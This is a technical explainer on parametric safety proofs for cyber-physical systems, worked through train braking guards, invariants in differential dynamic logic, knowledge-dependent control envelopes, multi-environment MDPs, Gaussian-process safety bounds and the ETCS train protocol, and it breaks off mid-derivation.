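# Parametric safety proofs: proving a system safe for every state of knowledge it may be in

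## What a parametric safety proof is and how it differs from verifying one model

A parametric safety proof is a mathematical proof, finished before a system goes into service, that the system stays safe for every value its uncertain quantities may take. The proof leaves those quantities as symbols and gives the permissible actions as a function of what the system knows about them. Few actions are permissible when the system knows little, and more become permissible under the same proof as measurements narrow the uncertainty.

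Parametric safety proofs belong to formal verification, the part of computer science that proves how a program or machine behaves, whereas testing can only sample its behavior. The systems considered here are cyber-physical, such as trains, aircraft and robots, in which a computer makes decisions at intervals while physical motion continues in between. Engineers usually start with a model, a mathematical description of how the machine moves and what its controller may do, and then prove that nothing the model allows leads to a forbidden state. If the model assumes that a train brakes at 1 m/s² but the real brakes manage only 0.8, the theorem is still true of the model, but it doesn't show that the real train is safe.

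One remedy is to write a pessimistic braking figure into the model, but the train then always approaches stations slowly, even when its brakes are excellent. Feng, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs*, avoid this by writing the controller's limits in terms of bounds that may tighten while the system runs, and proving those limits safe once, in advance. Their framework is for agents that learn by trial and error. The proved limits act as a shield, a run-time component that checks each proposed action and replaces any that fails. Their simplest example is a train.

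### A train that must stop in time

The train is at position x on a flat track and moves at speed v. The network's scheduler has cleared the track ahead of it up to a point e, beyond which there may be obstacles or other trains. The controller chooses at least once every T seconds whether to brake at rate B or accelerate at rate A. The safety property, the condition that must always hold, is x ≤ e.

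Suppose B = 1 m/s², A = 1 m/s², T = 1 s and the train is moving at 20 m/s (72 km/h). At that braking rate, it takes 20 seconds to stop. Its average speed over that time is 10 m/s, so it covers 200 m. In general, the braking distance from speed v is v²/(2B).

Accelerating needs more room, because a full second may pass before the controller gets another chance to decide. In that second the train covers 20 m at its present speed and another half metre because it is speeding up. It is then doing 21 m/s, and stopping from there takes 21²/2 = 220.5 m. The total is 241 m. In symbols, accelerating is acceptable only if

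```
vT + AT²/2 + (v + AT)²/2B ≤ e − x
```

A condition like this, attached to an action, is called a guard. When the train has between 200 and 241 m left, it can still stop, but it has to start braking now.

The guard defines a control envelope, the set of actions that the proof shows to be safe in a given situation. At 20 m/s, the envelope contains both actions when at least 241 m remain and only braking when less remains. *CESAR* (Kabra, Laurent and colleagues, 2023) stresses that proving an envelope safe, rather than a particular controller, lets one result serve many controllers, each tuned for a different purpose, including industrial ones too complicated to verify directly. However a controller chooses its actions, one only has to prove that they stay inside the envelope.

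A plausible guard is not yet a proof, though. The train makes its choice again and again, and the argument has to survive every repetition. The standard tool for this is an invariant: a condition that is true at the start, that every step preserves, and that implies safety. For the train it is

```
x + v²/2B ≤ e
```

The invariant means that the train could still stop in time if it began braking now. It implies x ≤ e, since v²/2B is never negative. Braking preserves the invariant because x grows at rate v while v²/2B shrinks at the same rate, which keeps their sum constant. Accelerating increases the sum throughout the cycle, so the sum is largest at the end, and the guard compares that final value with e. The train that had 241 m left when it accelerated has 220.5 m one second later and needs all of it to stop. Full braking therefore remains available as a fallback whenever the invariant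 holds.

### Reading the formula

Differential dynamic logic, or dL, expresses the whole claim in one line. It is a logic for systems that mix discrete decisions with motion described by differential equations, and Platzer (2019), in *Overview of Logical Foundations of Cyber-Physical Systems*, gives an informal account of it. The claim is `Init → [(Ctrl; Plant)*] Safe`, where for the train

```
Init:   A > 0 ∧ B > 0 ∧ T > 0 ∧ x + v²/2B ≤ e
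Ctrl:   (a := −B) ∪ (?(x + vT + AT²/2 + (v + AT)²/2B ≤ e); a := A)
Plant:  t := 0; {x' = v, v' = a, t' = 1 & t ≤ T ∧ v ≥ 0}
Safe:   x ≤ e
```

∧ means "and". The assignment `a := −B` sets the acceleration to −B, and ∪ means that either of two branches may run. A question mark introduces a test, and dL discards any run that fails it, so the accelerating branch can run only when the guard holds. A semicolon means "and then". Plant, the control engineer's word for the physical process, starts a clock and lets the train move for any length of time, as long as the clock stays at or below T and the speed stays at or above zero. The star repeats controller and plant any number of times, including none.

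The square brackets express the safety claim. For any program α, `[α]P` means that P holds after every run of α. With angle brackets, `⟨α⟩P` means that P holds after at least one run of α, and proofs use this to state that the controller always has an action available. The line therefore means, with no time limit, that if Init holds, the train has not passed e, however many turns the controller and the plant take and whichever of its available actions the controller picks.

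A dL formula is valid only if it is true in all states, that is, for every assignment of real numbers to its variables. The formula above uses the symbols A, B and T instead of the numbers from the worked example, so a proof of it covers the train that brakes at 1 m/s², a freight train that brakes at 0.3 m/s², and trains with any other positive braking rate. In that limited sense, the textbook proof is already parametric. However, B also appears in the guard, so the controller cannot evaluate the guard without knowing the train's braking rate.

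### When the train's response is unknown

In Feng and colleagues' variation, the controller lacks that knowledge. It commands an acceleration u between −B and A, but the train's actual acceleration is θu + φ, where θ is a positive factor, φ is a constant offset, and the controller knows neither. One might think of θ as the condition of the motors and brakes and φ as a slight gradient.

θ and φ are parameters, quantities whose values the proof leaves open. Each choice of values that the assumptions allow gives one train, and the set of all these trains is the model family. The controller's knowledge state is what it has established about θ and φ so far, which amounts to the part of the family it has not ruled out. The controller stores this knowledge as bound parameters, which are numbers it can read that reliably lie above or below the unknowns. The train needs three of them: a lower bound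 θ⁻ and an upper bound θ⁺ on θ, and an upper bound φ⁺ on φ.

The new guard comes from the old one by putting the least favourable value in each place. For a positive command u, the actual acceleration is at most θ⁺u + φ⁺. Under full braking the train slows at the rate θB − φ, which is at least θ⁻B − φ⁺. Accelerating is acceptable if

```
vT + (θ⁺u + φ⁺)T²/2 + (v + (θ⁺u + φ⁺)T)² / 2(θ⁻B − φ⁺) ≤ e − x
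```

and the invariant becomes x + v²/2(θ⁻B − φ⁺) ≤ e, together with the requirement that the guaranteed braking rate θ⁻B − φ⁺ be positive. If the controller can say only that θ is at least 0.5 and φ at most 0.5, no distance is long enough. (The formula is the worst case for commands of zero or more. With a braking command, the weakest response comes from the lower bound on θ, and the guard would need θ⁻ where it has θ⁺.)

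At 20 m/s and with the full command u = A = 1 m/s², three knowledge states compare as follows.

| What the controller knows | Largest possible acceleration | Guaranteed braking | Needed to stop | Needed to accelerate one more cycle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| θ in [0.5, 1.5], φ at most 0.1 | 1.6 m/s² | 0.4 m/s² | 500 m | 604 m |
| θ in [0.9, 1.1], φ at most 0.05 | 1.15 m/s² | 0.85 m/s² | 235 m | 284 m |
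| θ = 1, φ = 0 exactly | 1 m/s² | 1 m/s² | 200 m | 241 m |

The 604 m in the first row consist of 20 m of travel at the present speed, 0.8 m from the largest possible acceleration, and 21.6²/0.8 = 583.2 m of braking from the resulting speed. All three rows may describe the same physical train. Ignorance alone adds 363 m to the track it needs, nearly all of it in the braking term. Learning how well this train brakes is therefore far more useful than learning how hard it accelerates.

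With 550 m remaining, the guard in the first knowledge state rejects full acceleration but accepts commands up to about 0.32 m/s². In the second state, it accepts the full 1 m/s². The envelope has grown even though the train, the track and the proof have not changed.

With 300 m remaining, a controller in the first knowledge state cannot establish the invariant, so the theorem does not apply to it, even if the train would in fact stop with 100 m to spare. The theorem guarantees safety only for controllers that knew enough at the start to establish the invariant.

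One proof covers all three rows of the table because it uses symbols for the bounds instead of numbers such as 0.5 and 1.5. The central formula that Feng and colleagues have to prove is that if the assumptions, the bounds and the invariant hold now, then the invariant holds after every run of the controller and the plant. This formula contains the unknown symbols θ, φ, θ⁻, θ⁺ and φ⁺ as well as variables, so "valid" means true in every state and under every interpretation of those symbols. The values in each row can therefore be substituted after the proof is done.

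If the bounds tighten in the middle of a journey, a train that was inside the invariant stays inside it. The invariant depends on the bounds, but tighter bounds can only raise θ⁻B − φ⁺, which shortens the braking distance in the invariant. The framework accepts only invariants for which better knowledge never turns a state that counted as safe into one that does not. The proof assumes that the bounds are correct, and producing them from noisy measurements is a separate statistical problem.

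### Four claims, one word

People use "we proved it safe" to mean at least four different things. Here, p denotes the true parameter values, P the set of all values the assumptions allow, and K a knowledge state, which is a subset of P that contains p.

1. **Safe for one model.** Fix p at particular numbers, say θ = 1 and φ = 0, and prove the formula for those. The guard asks for 241 m. If the numbers are wrong, the guarantee is gone.
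2. **Safe for the worst case of a fixed set.** Find one controller that is safe for every p in P. With P as in the first row of the table, the guard asks for 604 m on the first day and on every day after it, whatever the train's sensors have recorded in the meantime.
3. **Safe if a condition on the parameters holds.** Prove that a constraint C(p) implies safety, as Platzer and Quesel, in *Logical Verification and Systematic Parametric Analysis in Train Control*, did for the European Train Control System. An engineer can use such a condition to choose design values or to reject unsuitable trains. A controller already under way, which does not know p, cannot check whether C(p) is true.
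4. **Safe for every knowledge state, with an envelope that depends on it.** Prove that for every K, and for every p in K, the controller that uses K keeps the train safe. The guard asks for 604 m, or 284, or 241, according to what K is at the time.

The last of these is the parametric safety proof in the full sense, and it includes the first two as extreme cases. If K is all of P, the result is the worst-case controller, and if K has shrunk to the single point p, it is the controller for one known model. In practice, a parametric proof is combined with a conditional claim. The adaptive train proof, for example, is conditional on θ and the guaranteed braking rate both being positive.

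The knowledge-dependent proof is harder to construct because it involves more symbols at once, and someone has to find an invariant that works for all of them and improves as the bounds tighten. For a system whose parameters are well known and don't change, the one-model proof takes less work and gives the same envelope.

### Why the order of the quantifiers matters

"For every train there is a safe controller" lets the choice of controller depend on the train. "There is a controller that is safe for every train" is a stronger claim, because the controller must be chosen before anyone knows which train it is. The difference between the two can be several hundred metres of track.

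A controller built for θ = 1 and φ = 0 accepts full acceleration at 20 m/s with 241 m left before e. If the same controller is installed on a train with θ = 0.5 and φ = 0.1, its command of 1 m/s² produces an acceleration of 0.6 m/s². After one second the train is moving at 20.6 m/s with about 221 m left. Full braking slows it by only 0.4 m/s², so it needs about 530 m to stop and comes to rest some 310 m past e. The first statement is true of these two trains, because each has a safe controller of its own, but it doesn't help anyone who can't tell which train they have.

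The same distinction has been worked out most carefully for Markov decision processes, which are finite-state models where each action leads to the next state with given probabilities. Andriushchenko, Češka and colleagues (2024), in *Policies Grow on Trees*, describe a robot that carries coffee across a slippery room to a desk, with a chair standing somewhere in the way. The specification is a 99% success rate. The robot scans the room on entering, so its policy may depend on where the chair is: round by the bottom right corner if the chair is in the upper left, along the left wall if the chair is on the right. (With a chair near the entrance, no policy reaches 99%.)

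For such families, finding a winning policy for each model separately takes time polynomial in the size of the models and linear in their number. Deciding whether a single policy that ignores the past wins on all of them is NP-complete, so no polynomial-time method is known. The problem is in general harder when the policy may use memory.

Memory also makes a single policy worth having. In *Multiple-Environment Markov Decision Processes* (2014), Raskin and Sankur posed the problem of finding one controller with guarantees against every environment in a set, without knowing in advance which one it faces. *The Value Problem for Multiple-Environment MDPs with Parity Objective* (Chatterjee, Doyen and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the problem with a 52-card deck that is missing one card. The player may look at the top card and reshuffle as often as they like, and must finally name the missing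 card. Each possible missing card is a different environment, so no fixed guess wins in all 52. The player can still win in every environment with probability 1 by remembering which cards have appeared, continuing until they have seen 51 different ones, and then naming the other.

That strategy is the same in every environment, but the actions it prescribes vary because they depend on past observations. Chatterjee and colleagues define the player's knowledge after a sequence of observations as the set of environments in which that sequence was possible. This is the card-game version of a knowledge state, and it shows how a parametric safety proof allows both prior commitment and adaptive behaviour. The engineers fix one controller for all trains before deployment, and the controller takes the current bounds as an input.

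If someone has added a duplicate card to the deck instead of removing one, seeing any one card doesn't rule out any possibility. The player can only count how often each card appears, and counting for long enough makes a wrong conclusion unlikely but never impossible. Noisy sensor measurements of a train's acceleration are much more like the duplicate card than the missing one.

A safety claim about a family of models can concern either its worst member or an average over its members. Bordais and Raskin (2026) compare the two in *Multi-Environment MDPs with Prior and Universal Semantics*. Under the universal reading, an adversary picks the environment, and under the prior reading, it is drawn from a known probability distribution. They prove that the readings agree about which goals a strategy can achieve with certainty, provided the distribution gives every environment some weight. For goals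 achieved with lower probability, the readings can differ. Suppose one train in a thousand has very weak brakes and a one-in-a-thousand risk of overrunning e, while all the others are perfectly safe. The average risk is then one in a million, but the universal reading doesn't allow a claim that the risk is that low, because the claim must hold for every train. The phrase "for every p in K" expresses the universal reading.

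### What the controller may read

The framework of Feng and colleagues enforces the right order of quantifiers through its syntax. A controller may mention the known constants, the current position and speed, and the bounds, but not θ or φ. If the guard contained θ, the formula would still be valid and the proof would probably be easier, but the theorem would be about a controller that nobody can build, since no instrument on the train displays θ. Logically, a controller that reads θ is chosen after seeing the train, so the theorem would show only that each train has some safe controller, rather than that a single controller is safe for every train.

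The other parts of the model have the opposite restriction. The plant may mention θ and φ but none of the bounds, because the train's motion does not depend on what anyone knows about it. The safety property may not mention the bounds either, because otherwise a controller could become safe by knowing less, or the point e could move as measurements came in. Knowledge enters the model only in the choice of action and the invariant that justifies that choice.

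### Other things that go by the name "parametric"

In the verification of computer protocols, a parametric (or parameterised) proof usually shows that a design is correct for any number of participants. The parameter is a whole number n, such as the number of processors sharing a memory, and the proof is difficult because the size of the system changes with n. The train, by contrast, has a fixed number of variables, and its parameters are real numbers in its equations of motion.

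"Parametric" can also describe the requirement. *Efficient Dynamic Shielding for Parametric Safety Specifications* (2025) presents shields for cases where the safety rule may change during operation, prepared in advance for all the rules that may come up. Applied to the train, this would mean a family of stopping rules for one known train, whereas the adaptive train proof keeps the rule x ≤ e fixed and varies the train.

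Machine learning uses "parameters" in a third sense, to mean a neural network's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. The formulas above contain no weights. Work on learned controllers in dL, such as *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic* (2024), also models the envelope separately from the network, which may learn to weigh braking against other aims within that envelope. The same guard applies whether the network has a hundred weights or a billion, and retraining the network does not affect the proof of the envelope. But a change in the brakes changes θ, and if θ moves outside the bounds the controller is using, the guarantee lapses.

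## Write down what is unknown and what the agent can know

Anyone proving a claim about a whole family of trains must first specify how the trains may differ. That choice determines which real trains the theorem covers. It also determines how long a measurement stays useful, because some unknowns stay constant while others change.

### Constants and disturbances

The simplest description is an unknown constant, such as θ or φ in the first adaptive train. Whatever the controller establishes about it stays true for the rest of the journey, so the bounds only tighten. An unknown constant can also be a yes or no. In one case study by Feng and colleagues, an aircraft has to avoid an intruder in its airspace, and the unknown is whether the intruder follows the rules of the collision avoidance system ACAS X. An intruder that follows them is also trying to avoid a collision, but the shield has to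 treat any other intruder as an adversary.

Gusts of wind vary over time, so engineers usually model them with a bounded disturbance, a term d in the equations of motion that may take any value within fixed limits at every instant. Reachability analysis, which computes all the states a system can reach, typically uses such terms. One procedure in *Verifiably Safe Off-Model Reinforcement Learning* (Fulton and Platzer, 2019) automatically adds a disturbance term to a verified dL model, adjusts the controller's guards and modifies the proof to match.

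When we model an unknown as a disturbance, we assume nothing about how it changes from one moment to the next. This makes the assumption hard to violate, but it also means that past measurements provide no information about future values. Suppose θ = 1, the offset is at most 0.1 m/s², and the train is moving at 20 m/s. It then needs up to 222 m to stop. If the offset is constant and measurements show that it is at most 0.02 m/s², this distance falls to 204 m. It stays at 222 m if the offset is a disturbance, even if all the offsets measured in the last hour were small.

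Modeling the unknowns as a disturbance also loses structure. If θ is between 0.5 and 1.5 and φ is between −0.1 and 0.1, one could replace θu + φ with u + d, where d is anywhere between −0.6 and 0.6. Under full braking, both models guarantee a deceleration of at least 0.4 m/s². When the train coasts at u = 0, however, the acceleration can reach 0.6 m/s² in the model with a disturbance but only 0.1 m/s² in the model with constants, because the range of d stays the same even though the error shrinks with the command.

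(In finite-state probabilistic models, the unknown quantity is a transition probability, and the description is an interval or an expression in unknown parameters.)

### A slope nobody has surveyed

Many unknowns vary, but not arbitrarily. In a second train model, Feng and colleagues send the train over hills. Gravity adds an acceleration f(x) at position x, positive when the track runs downhill, and f is an unknown function. The model assumes that −A ≤ f(x) ≤ F everywhere, with F smaller than the braking rate B, so that the brakes can overcome the steepest descent. It also assumes

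```
|f(x) − f(y)| ≤ k·|x − y|   for all positions x and y
```

A function with this property is k-Lipschitz, which here means that its value changes by at most k per metre. These are hard constraints, with no probabilities involved. The family contains every track that satisfies them, and no finite set of numerical parameters could describe all of these tracks.

Suppose F = 0.3 m/s², a descent of about 3%, k = 0.0005 m/s² per metre, and the controller has established that f is at most 0.05 m/s² where the train is now. Then f may be as high as 0.1 m/s² a hundred metres further on and 0.3 m/s² five hundred metres on, where the measurement adds nothing to the assumption that f never exceeds F. A train at 20 m/s with brakes of 1 m/s² needs 200 m to stop even on the flat, so the bound has already loosened over much of the track that matters for braking.

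Feng and colleagues distinguish two kinds of bound. A global bound, such as θ⁻ ≤ θ, doesn't depend on the state and holds wherever the train goes. A local bound, such as f(x) ≤ f̄, depends on the position x. The run-time system must supply a correct value of f̄ at the start of every control cycle, but f(x) may exceed that value once the train moves.

This is a problem for the proof because an invariant must stay true while the train moves. The solution is to keep a running upper bound y on f(x). At the start of each cycle, the controller lowers y to f̄ if f̄ is smaller. While the train moves, y grows at the rate kv, which is 0.01 per second at 20 m/s. The train covers v metres per second and f can rise by at most k per metre, so f(x) can't exceed y. The invariant can therefore use y, and the proof for sloping track derives a braking distance from it.

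Modelling the unknown as a function of position also lets the agent reuse earlier information, which modelling it as a disturbance does not. If a train returns to a point on a hill where it once established f ≤ 0.05, that bound still holds, and f is at most 0.1 within 100 m on either side. An unknown function of distance travelled, with a limit on how fast it may change, can similarly describe brakes that wear.

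### Which part may mention what

In Feng and colleagues' language, the ban on a controller that reads θ is one of a set of rules that limit which symbols each part of a shield specification may use. A specification contains known constants such as A and B, unknowns such as θ and f, bound parameters such as θ⁻ and f̄, and state variables such as x, v and y, which change as the system runs. The function f counts as fixed, like θ, even though its value differs from place to place.

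| Part | Constants | State variables | Unknowns | Bound parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assumptions | yes | no | yes | no |
| Definition of a bound | yes | yes, which makes it local | yes | only its own |
| Controller | yes | yes | no | yes |
| Plant | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Safety property | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Invariant | yes | yes | yes | global ones only |
| Description of a measurement | yes | yes | yes | no |

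The invariant can contain unknowns because nobody has to evaluate it while the train is running. For sloping track, it includes the condition y ≥ f(x), which the proof needs even though no instrument could check it.

The safety property may also mention unknowns. In another case study, a robot with a lamp has to cross a river at night by a bridge whose position it doesn't know. How the robot moves is fully known, but the robot doesn't know which places are safe, so the unknown appears in the safety property rather than in the plant.

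Every bound must also have a direction, so that if 0.05 is a correct upper bound, 0.06 is one too. A cautious estimate is then always acceptable, and the run-time system can round towards the safe side without a new proof.

### A list of candidate models

Bounds on a number or a function are a fairly recent addition to dL shields. Earlier, in 2018, Fulton and Platzer published Justified Speculative Control, in which a monitor derived from one verified dL model restricts a learning agent. Its guarantee depended on that model being accurate. A year later they replaced the single model with a finite list. Each model in the list has its own safety proof and two run-time checks, one for whether an action is safe under that model and one for whether the model is consistent with what has just happened.

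At every step, the algorithm deletes the models that are inconsistent with the last observed change of state. It then works out which actions are safe under all the remaining models, and the learning agent picks one of those. The system stays safe if the true model is on the list at the start. Observations never contradict the true model, so the algorithm never deletes it, and every action the agent takes is therefore safe under that model.

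Deleting models makes more actions available, so the agent has a reason to experiment. Fulton and Platzer describe a version that favours actions likely to expose a wrong model. They prove that the list shrinks to the true model with probability 1 if, in every state and for every wrong model, some action is safe under all the models and would distinguish that wrong model from the true one. This condition is demanding because two models of a train's brakes, for example, may make the same predictions until somebody brakes hard.

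In a simulated cruise control test, the car's acceleration was off by an unknown factor, which was redrawn for each of 1,000 training episodes. The method had no crashes, compared with 204 for Justified Speculative Control.

A list of models works well for differences of kind, such as whether an obstacle stands still, moves in a straight line or weaves from side to side, or whether a pedestrian stays on the pavement or steps into the road. It is less suited to a continuous quantity. Fulton and Platzer point out that when a parameter has a continuous range, checking an action against all the models requires something extra, such as cutting the range into discrete values. If the list contains θ = 0.5, 1 and 1.5 and the real train has θ = 0.8, an exact measurement rules out all three models. The theorem then no longer applies, and the algorithm as published would allow every action because no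 models remain to check actions against.

Deletion also requires noise-free observations, because a single odd reading from a noisy sensor could remove the true model and invalidate the safety argument. Feng and colleagues present their framework as more general because it handles both continuous parameters and noisy observations.

### The dispute over Gaussian processes

Sometimes nobody can write down even the rough form of what is unknown, such as the airflow under a drone close to the floor. Engineers then often use a Gaussian process, a probability distribution over functions. The engineer chooses a kernel, a formula for how closely the function's values at two points are related. Measurements then give a best estimate μ(x) at every point and a standard deviation σ(x), which is small near the measurements and grows away from them. The engineer uses μ − βσ and μ + βσ as lower and upper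 bounds on the function, and a larger β makes these bounds more cautious.

Fisac, Akametalu and colleagues (2017), in *A General Safety Framework for Learning-Based Control in Uncertain Robotic Systems*, modelled the disturbance on a quadrotor in this way and recomputed its safe region as data came in. The system also compared the model's predictions with its measurements during flight. In one experiment, they switched on a fan that the model didn't account for. The quadrotor hit the ground repeatedly without the comparison. When the comparison was on, the system quickly detected the mismatch near the floor, and a safety controller kept the quadrotor clear. This check is probably the best reply to the worry that an engineer may have chosen the wrong kernel, since measurements can reveal a bad model. But it only works where the vehicle has data, and the guarantee in that experiment was local.

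Feng and colleagues grant that Gaussian processes are flexible, but object that the assumptions are hidden in the kernel, which makes the guarantees hard to interpret. They also call these assumptions "nearly impossible to validate experimentally", though they offer no experiment to support their objections. The most relevant evidence comes from safe Bayesian optimization, where an algorithm tunes a machine's settings by trial and must never try a setting whose performance falls below a threshold.

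For the band to be trustworthy there, β must account for the unknown function's norm in a reproducing kernel Hilbert space (RKHS), the space of functions associated with the kernel. Roughly speaking, the norm is a number that is larger for functions that vary more and faster. Fiedler, Menn and colleagues (2024), in *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization*, ran the standard algorithm, SafeOpt, 10,000 times on one synthetic function. When β was set to 2, a common shortcut, 2,862 runs tried an unsafe setting. When β came from the proper formula, set to tolerate a 1% probability of failure, but the norm was entered as 2.5 instead of the true 10, there were still 1,338 such runs. With the true norm, no run tried an unsafe setting.

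The mathematics works if someone supplies a valid upper limit on the norm, but such a limit is hard to get. Fiedler, Menn and colleagues review the known ways of characterising the norm and find none that would let an engineer derive an upper limit from ordinary knowledge of a machine. Guessing a very large limit doesn't help either, because the band becomes so wide that the algorithm may never leave its starting region.

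Tokmak, Krishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces*, reply that the norm can be estimated from data. Their method generates many random functions that fit the measurements so far and picks a norm near the top of their range. In a test on 200 functions with known norms, the estimate was too low for only two. The method also tuned the controller of a real pendulum over 30 iterations without an unsafe trial. But its guarantee assumes that the real function's norm comes from the same distribution as the random functions' norms. Tokmak and colleagues concede that this is a prior belief about the function, but add that assuming a known norm, as SafeOpt does, is also a prior, and that estimating a Lipschitz constant is about as hard as estimating a norm.

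That last point applies to the sloping track as well, because k is no easier to validate by experiment alone. Two accurate measurements can show that k is too small, if their values differ by more than k times the distance between the measured points, but no number of measurements can show that k is large enough, because there may be a steeper stretch between two of those points. Estimating the constant is also circular, as *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* stresses, because it takes trials that already have to be safe.

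The advantage of k is that it can come from outside the experiment. *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control* (Fiedler, Menn and Trimpe, 2025) mentions physical knowledge and high-fidelity simulation as sources, and says that practitioners have to judge the assumption case by case. The assumption is well justified for the railway, because the rate at which the slope can change depends on how sharply the track curves in the vertical plane. k = 0.0005 corresponds to a smallest radius of about 20 km, which an engineer could read off the construction drawings, whereas no comparable document gives the RKHS norm of a hillside.

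Assuming a limit on a function's RKHS norm is also a stronger assumption than assuming a limit on how fast the function changes. With the usual smooth kernels, the first limit implies the second, but the second doesn't imply the first. Tokmak and colleagues use this implication in their own safety proof.

Feng and colleagues are therefore right that experiments can't validate the norm, but experiments can't validate a Lipschitz constant either. Hard constraints are preferable where there are independent grounds for them, as with track geometry. For the grip between wheel and rail, which a patch of wet leaves can change within a metre, a guessed k is no better than a guessed norm.

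*Adaptive Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning under Hidden-Parameter Dynamics Shifts* (Kwon, Ingebrand and colleagues, 2025) goes further and learns the description itself, without naming hidden quantities such as friction. The method trains a set of neural networks in advance, predicts the next state as a weighted sum of their outputs, and refits the weights as new data arrive. It sets a safety margin using conformal prediction, which ranks past prediction errors and picks a level that the next error should stay below with a chosen probability. The paper proves a link between prediction errors and the long-run average rate of unsafe steps. A limit of 0.01 on that rate allows one unsafe step in a hundred on average. The paper also gives no explicit set of parameter values for which the claim holds, so despite the similar title this is not a parametric safety proof.

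### Not knowing the current state

All these descriptions concern how the system behaves, but a controller may also be unsure where the system is. The train's guard uses its position and speed, and Feng and colleagues' framework assumes that both are known. If the position could be wrong by 5 m and the speed by 0.5 m/s, the train with brakes of 1 m/s² would have to allow for being 5 m further on and travelling at 20.5 m/s. It would then need to leave 215 m for stopping instead of 200 m.

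In general, the agent tracks the set of all states that fit the sensor readings, and accepts an action only if the guard holds for every state in the set. Each reading shrinks the set. Between readings the set grows, because an error of 0.5 m/s in speed adds half a metre of uncertainty about position every second. One could also treat θ as a state variable that never changes. Keeping θ separate from the state is useful because knowledge of θ stays valid, while knowledge of the position becomes outdated.

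Martins, Platzer and Leite (2019), in *Dynamic Doxastic Differential Dynamic Logic for Belief-Aware Cyber-Physical Systems*, build such sets into the logic itself. ("Doxastic" means "about belief".) They were motivated by air accidents in which sensor failures left pilots with false beliefs, and they cite three that killed 574 people. Their logic, d4L, extends dL with a formula B(P), which means that P is true in every world the agent considers possible. It also adds a learning operator, which changes the set of possible worlds without changing the physical world.

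The example is a very simplified aircraft that climbs or descends at 1,000 feet per second, and the pilot chooses which once a second. If the pilot knew the altitude, descending would be safe above 1,000 feet. But the altimeter may read too high by up to ε, so the pilot may descend only if they believe that the reading minus ε is above 1,000 feet. The proof combines this with the pilot's belief about the altimeter's error to conclude that the pilot believes the true altitude is above 1,000 feet. This belief no longer involves the reading and is purely about the physical world, so in d4L it is equivalent to the altitude actually being above 1,000 feet. The rest is an ordinary dL proof.

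Martins and colleagues acknowledge that this example can still be rewritten in plain dL by adding the reading as a variable, but they argue that such rewriting soon becomes error-prone. If the pilot may also descend gently when it is merely possible that the aircraft is high enough, the margin in that guard has to change from minus ε to plus ε, and the plain formula doesn't show why. In their own logic, agents can't learn differential equations or repeated programs, and beliefs can only be about the state of the world.

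d4L also allows beliefs to be false, whereas a knowledge state in a parametric proof contains the true values by definition. Feng and colleagues do without a belief operator. In their framework θ⁻ is an ordinary variable and θ⁻ ≤ θ an ordinary formula, so existing dL proof tools can handle them.

### Choosing a description

One specification can combine several of these descriptions. A train with worn brakes on a hilly line in gusty weather might need a constant for the brakes, a function for the slope and a disturbance for the wind.

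| Description | Suited to | What measurements do | What someone has to vouch for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unknown constant | Condition of the brakes, whether an intruder follows the rules | Tighten the bounds for good | The form of the equation, and that the value doesn't drift |
| Bounded disturbance | Wind gusts, jittery actuators | Nothing, as the limits stay fixed | The limits |
| Function under hard constraints | Slope of a track | Tighten the bound near the place of measurement | The limits and the rate of change k |
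| Finite list of models | Different kinds of behaviour, such as a pedestrian who may or may not cross | Delete the models they contradict | That one model on the list is accurate |
| Gaussian process | Forces for which nobody has an equation | Narrow the band near the data | The kernel, and a norm or a prior |
| Learned representation | Shifts in friction or mass, with plenty of training data | Refit the weights | That future prediction errors resemble past ones |
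| Set of possible states | Noisy position sensors and altimeters | Shrink the set until the system moves again | The limits on sensor error |

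## Find the conditions under which the system is safe

For one train on flat track, anyone who knows the braking distance formula can write down a guard and an invariant. Real control systems have more parts, and even an official specification may leave out the conditions that make them safe. In *European Train Control System* (2009), Platzer and Quesel built a model of that system (ETCS) from its official specification and found that the model allowed trains to collide. They then derived the missing conditions from the equations of motion and proved that weaker conditions would not be enough.

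### A protocol with gaps

At level 3 of ETCS, a radio block controller gives each train a movement authority, a stretch of track it may use, and extends it by radio as the train ahead moves on. If every train stays within its authority and the authorities never overlap, no two trains can collide. We therefore need to study only one train and its radio block controller, however many trains the network has.

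An authority consists of three numbers, e, d and r. The train must not go faster than d beyond the point e, and r is a recommended speed that it may briefly exceed. If d = 0, the train has to stop by e. In Platzer and Quesel's notation, the train is at position p, brakes at rate b and reacts within ε seconds (x, B and T in the flat-track example). The safety property is `p ≥ e → v ≤ d`.

An onboard speed supervisor may set any acceleration between −b and A while the train is below the recommended speed, and otherwise may only brake or coast. An automatic protection unit overrides the supervisor with full braking once the distance to e is at most SB ("start braking") or when an emergency message arrives. The radio block controller may send such a message or issue a new authority at any time.

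This skeleton is unsafe because it puts no condition on SB and almost none on new authorities. If SB is 50 m, a train moving at 20 m/s that can brake at 1 m/s² starts braking 150 m too late. No value of SB helps if the radio block controller suddenly orders the same train to stop within 10 m.

### Why one crash does not reveal the rule

A model checker, a program that searches a model's possible behaviours for a violation, can find crashes in such a skeleton. Suppose it reports that a train that brakes at 1 m/s², moving at 20 m/s with 190 m left, overruns e by 10 m. An engineer could rule out this crash by always keeping 200 m, ten seconds of travel, or v²/2b free. All three rules require 200 m here. At 40 m/s they require 200, 400 and 800 m, and only the last is enough. More counterexamples would expose the bad rules one by one, but they would not provide a formula for all speeds and all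 brakes.

Model checkers of the time, such as HyTech and PHAVer, also needed concrete numbers for most parameters. Some tools begin with a simplified model and refine it whenever the simplification causes a false alarm, but they stop at a genuine counterexample. As Platzer and Quesel point out, a model with free parameters has genuine counterexamples until someone finds all the conditions for safety.

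### Reading the condition off an unfinished proof

Their alternative, symbolic decomposition, tries to prove a claim that may well be false, keeping every parameter as a letter. The rules of dL break the program down piece by piece until only arithmetic about the current state remains. If that arithmetic is true for all values, the proof is complete. Otherwise, the formula that blocks the proof is the missing condition.

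They first set the controller aside and examined a train that does nothing but brake:

```
[p' = v, v' = −b & v ≥ 0] (p ≥ e → v ≤ d)
```

After t seconds of braking, the train's speed is v − bt and its position is p + vt − bt²/2. The claim thus becomes a statement about every t until the train stops: if p + vt − bt²/2 ≥ e, then v − bt ≤ d. Quantifier elimination, an algorithm that turns a statement about all values of t into an equivalent one without t, leaves

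```
v² − d² ≤ 2b(e − p)
```

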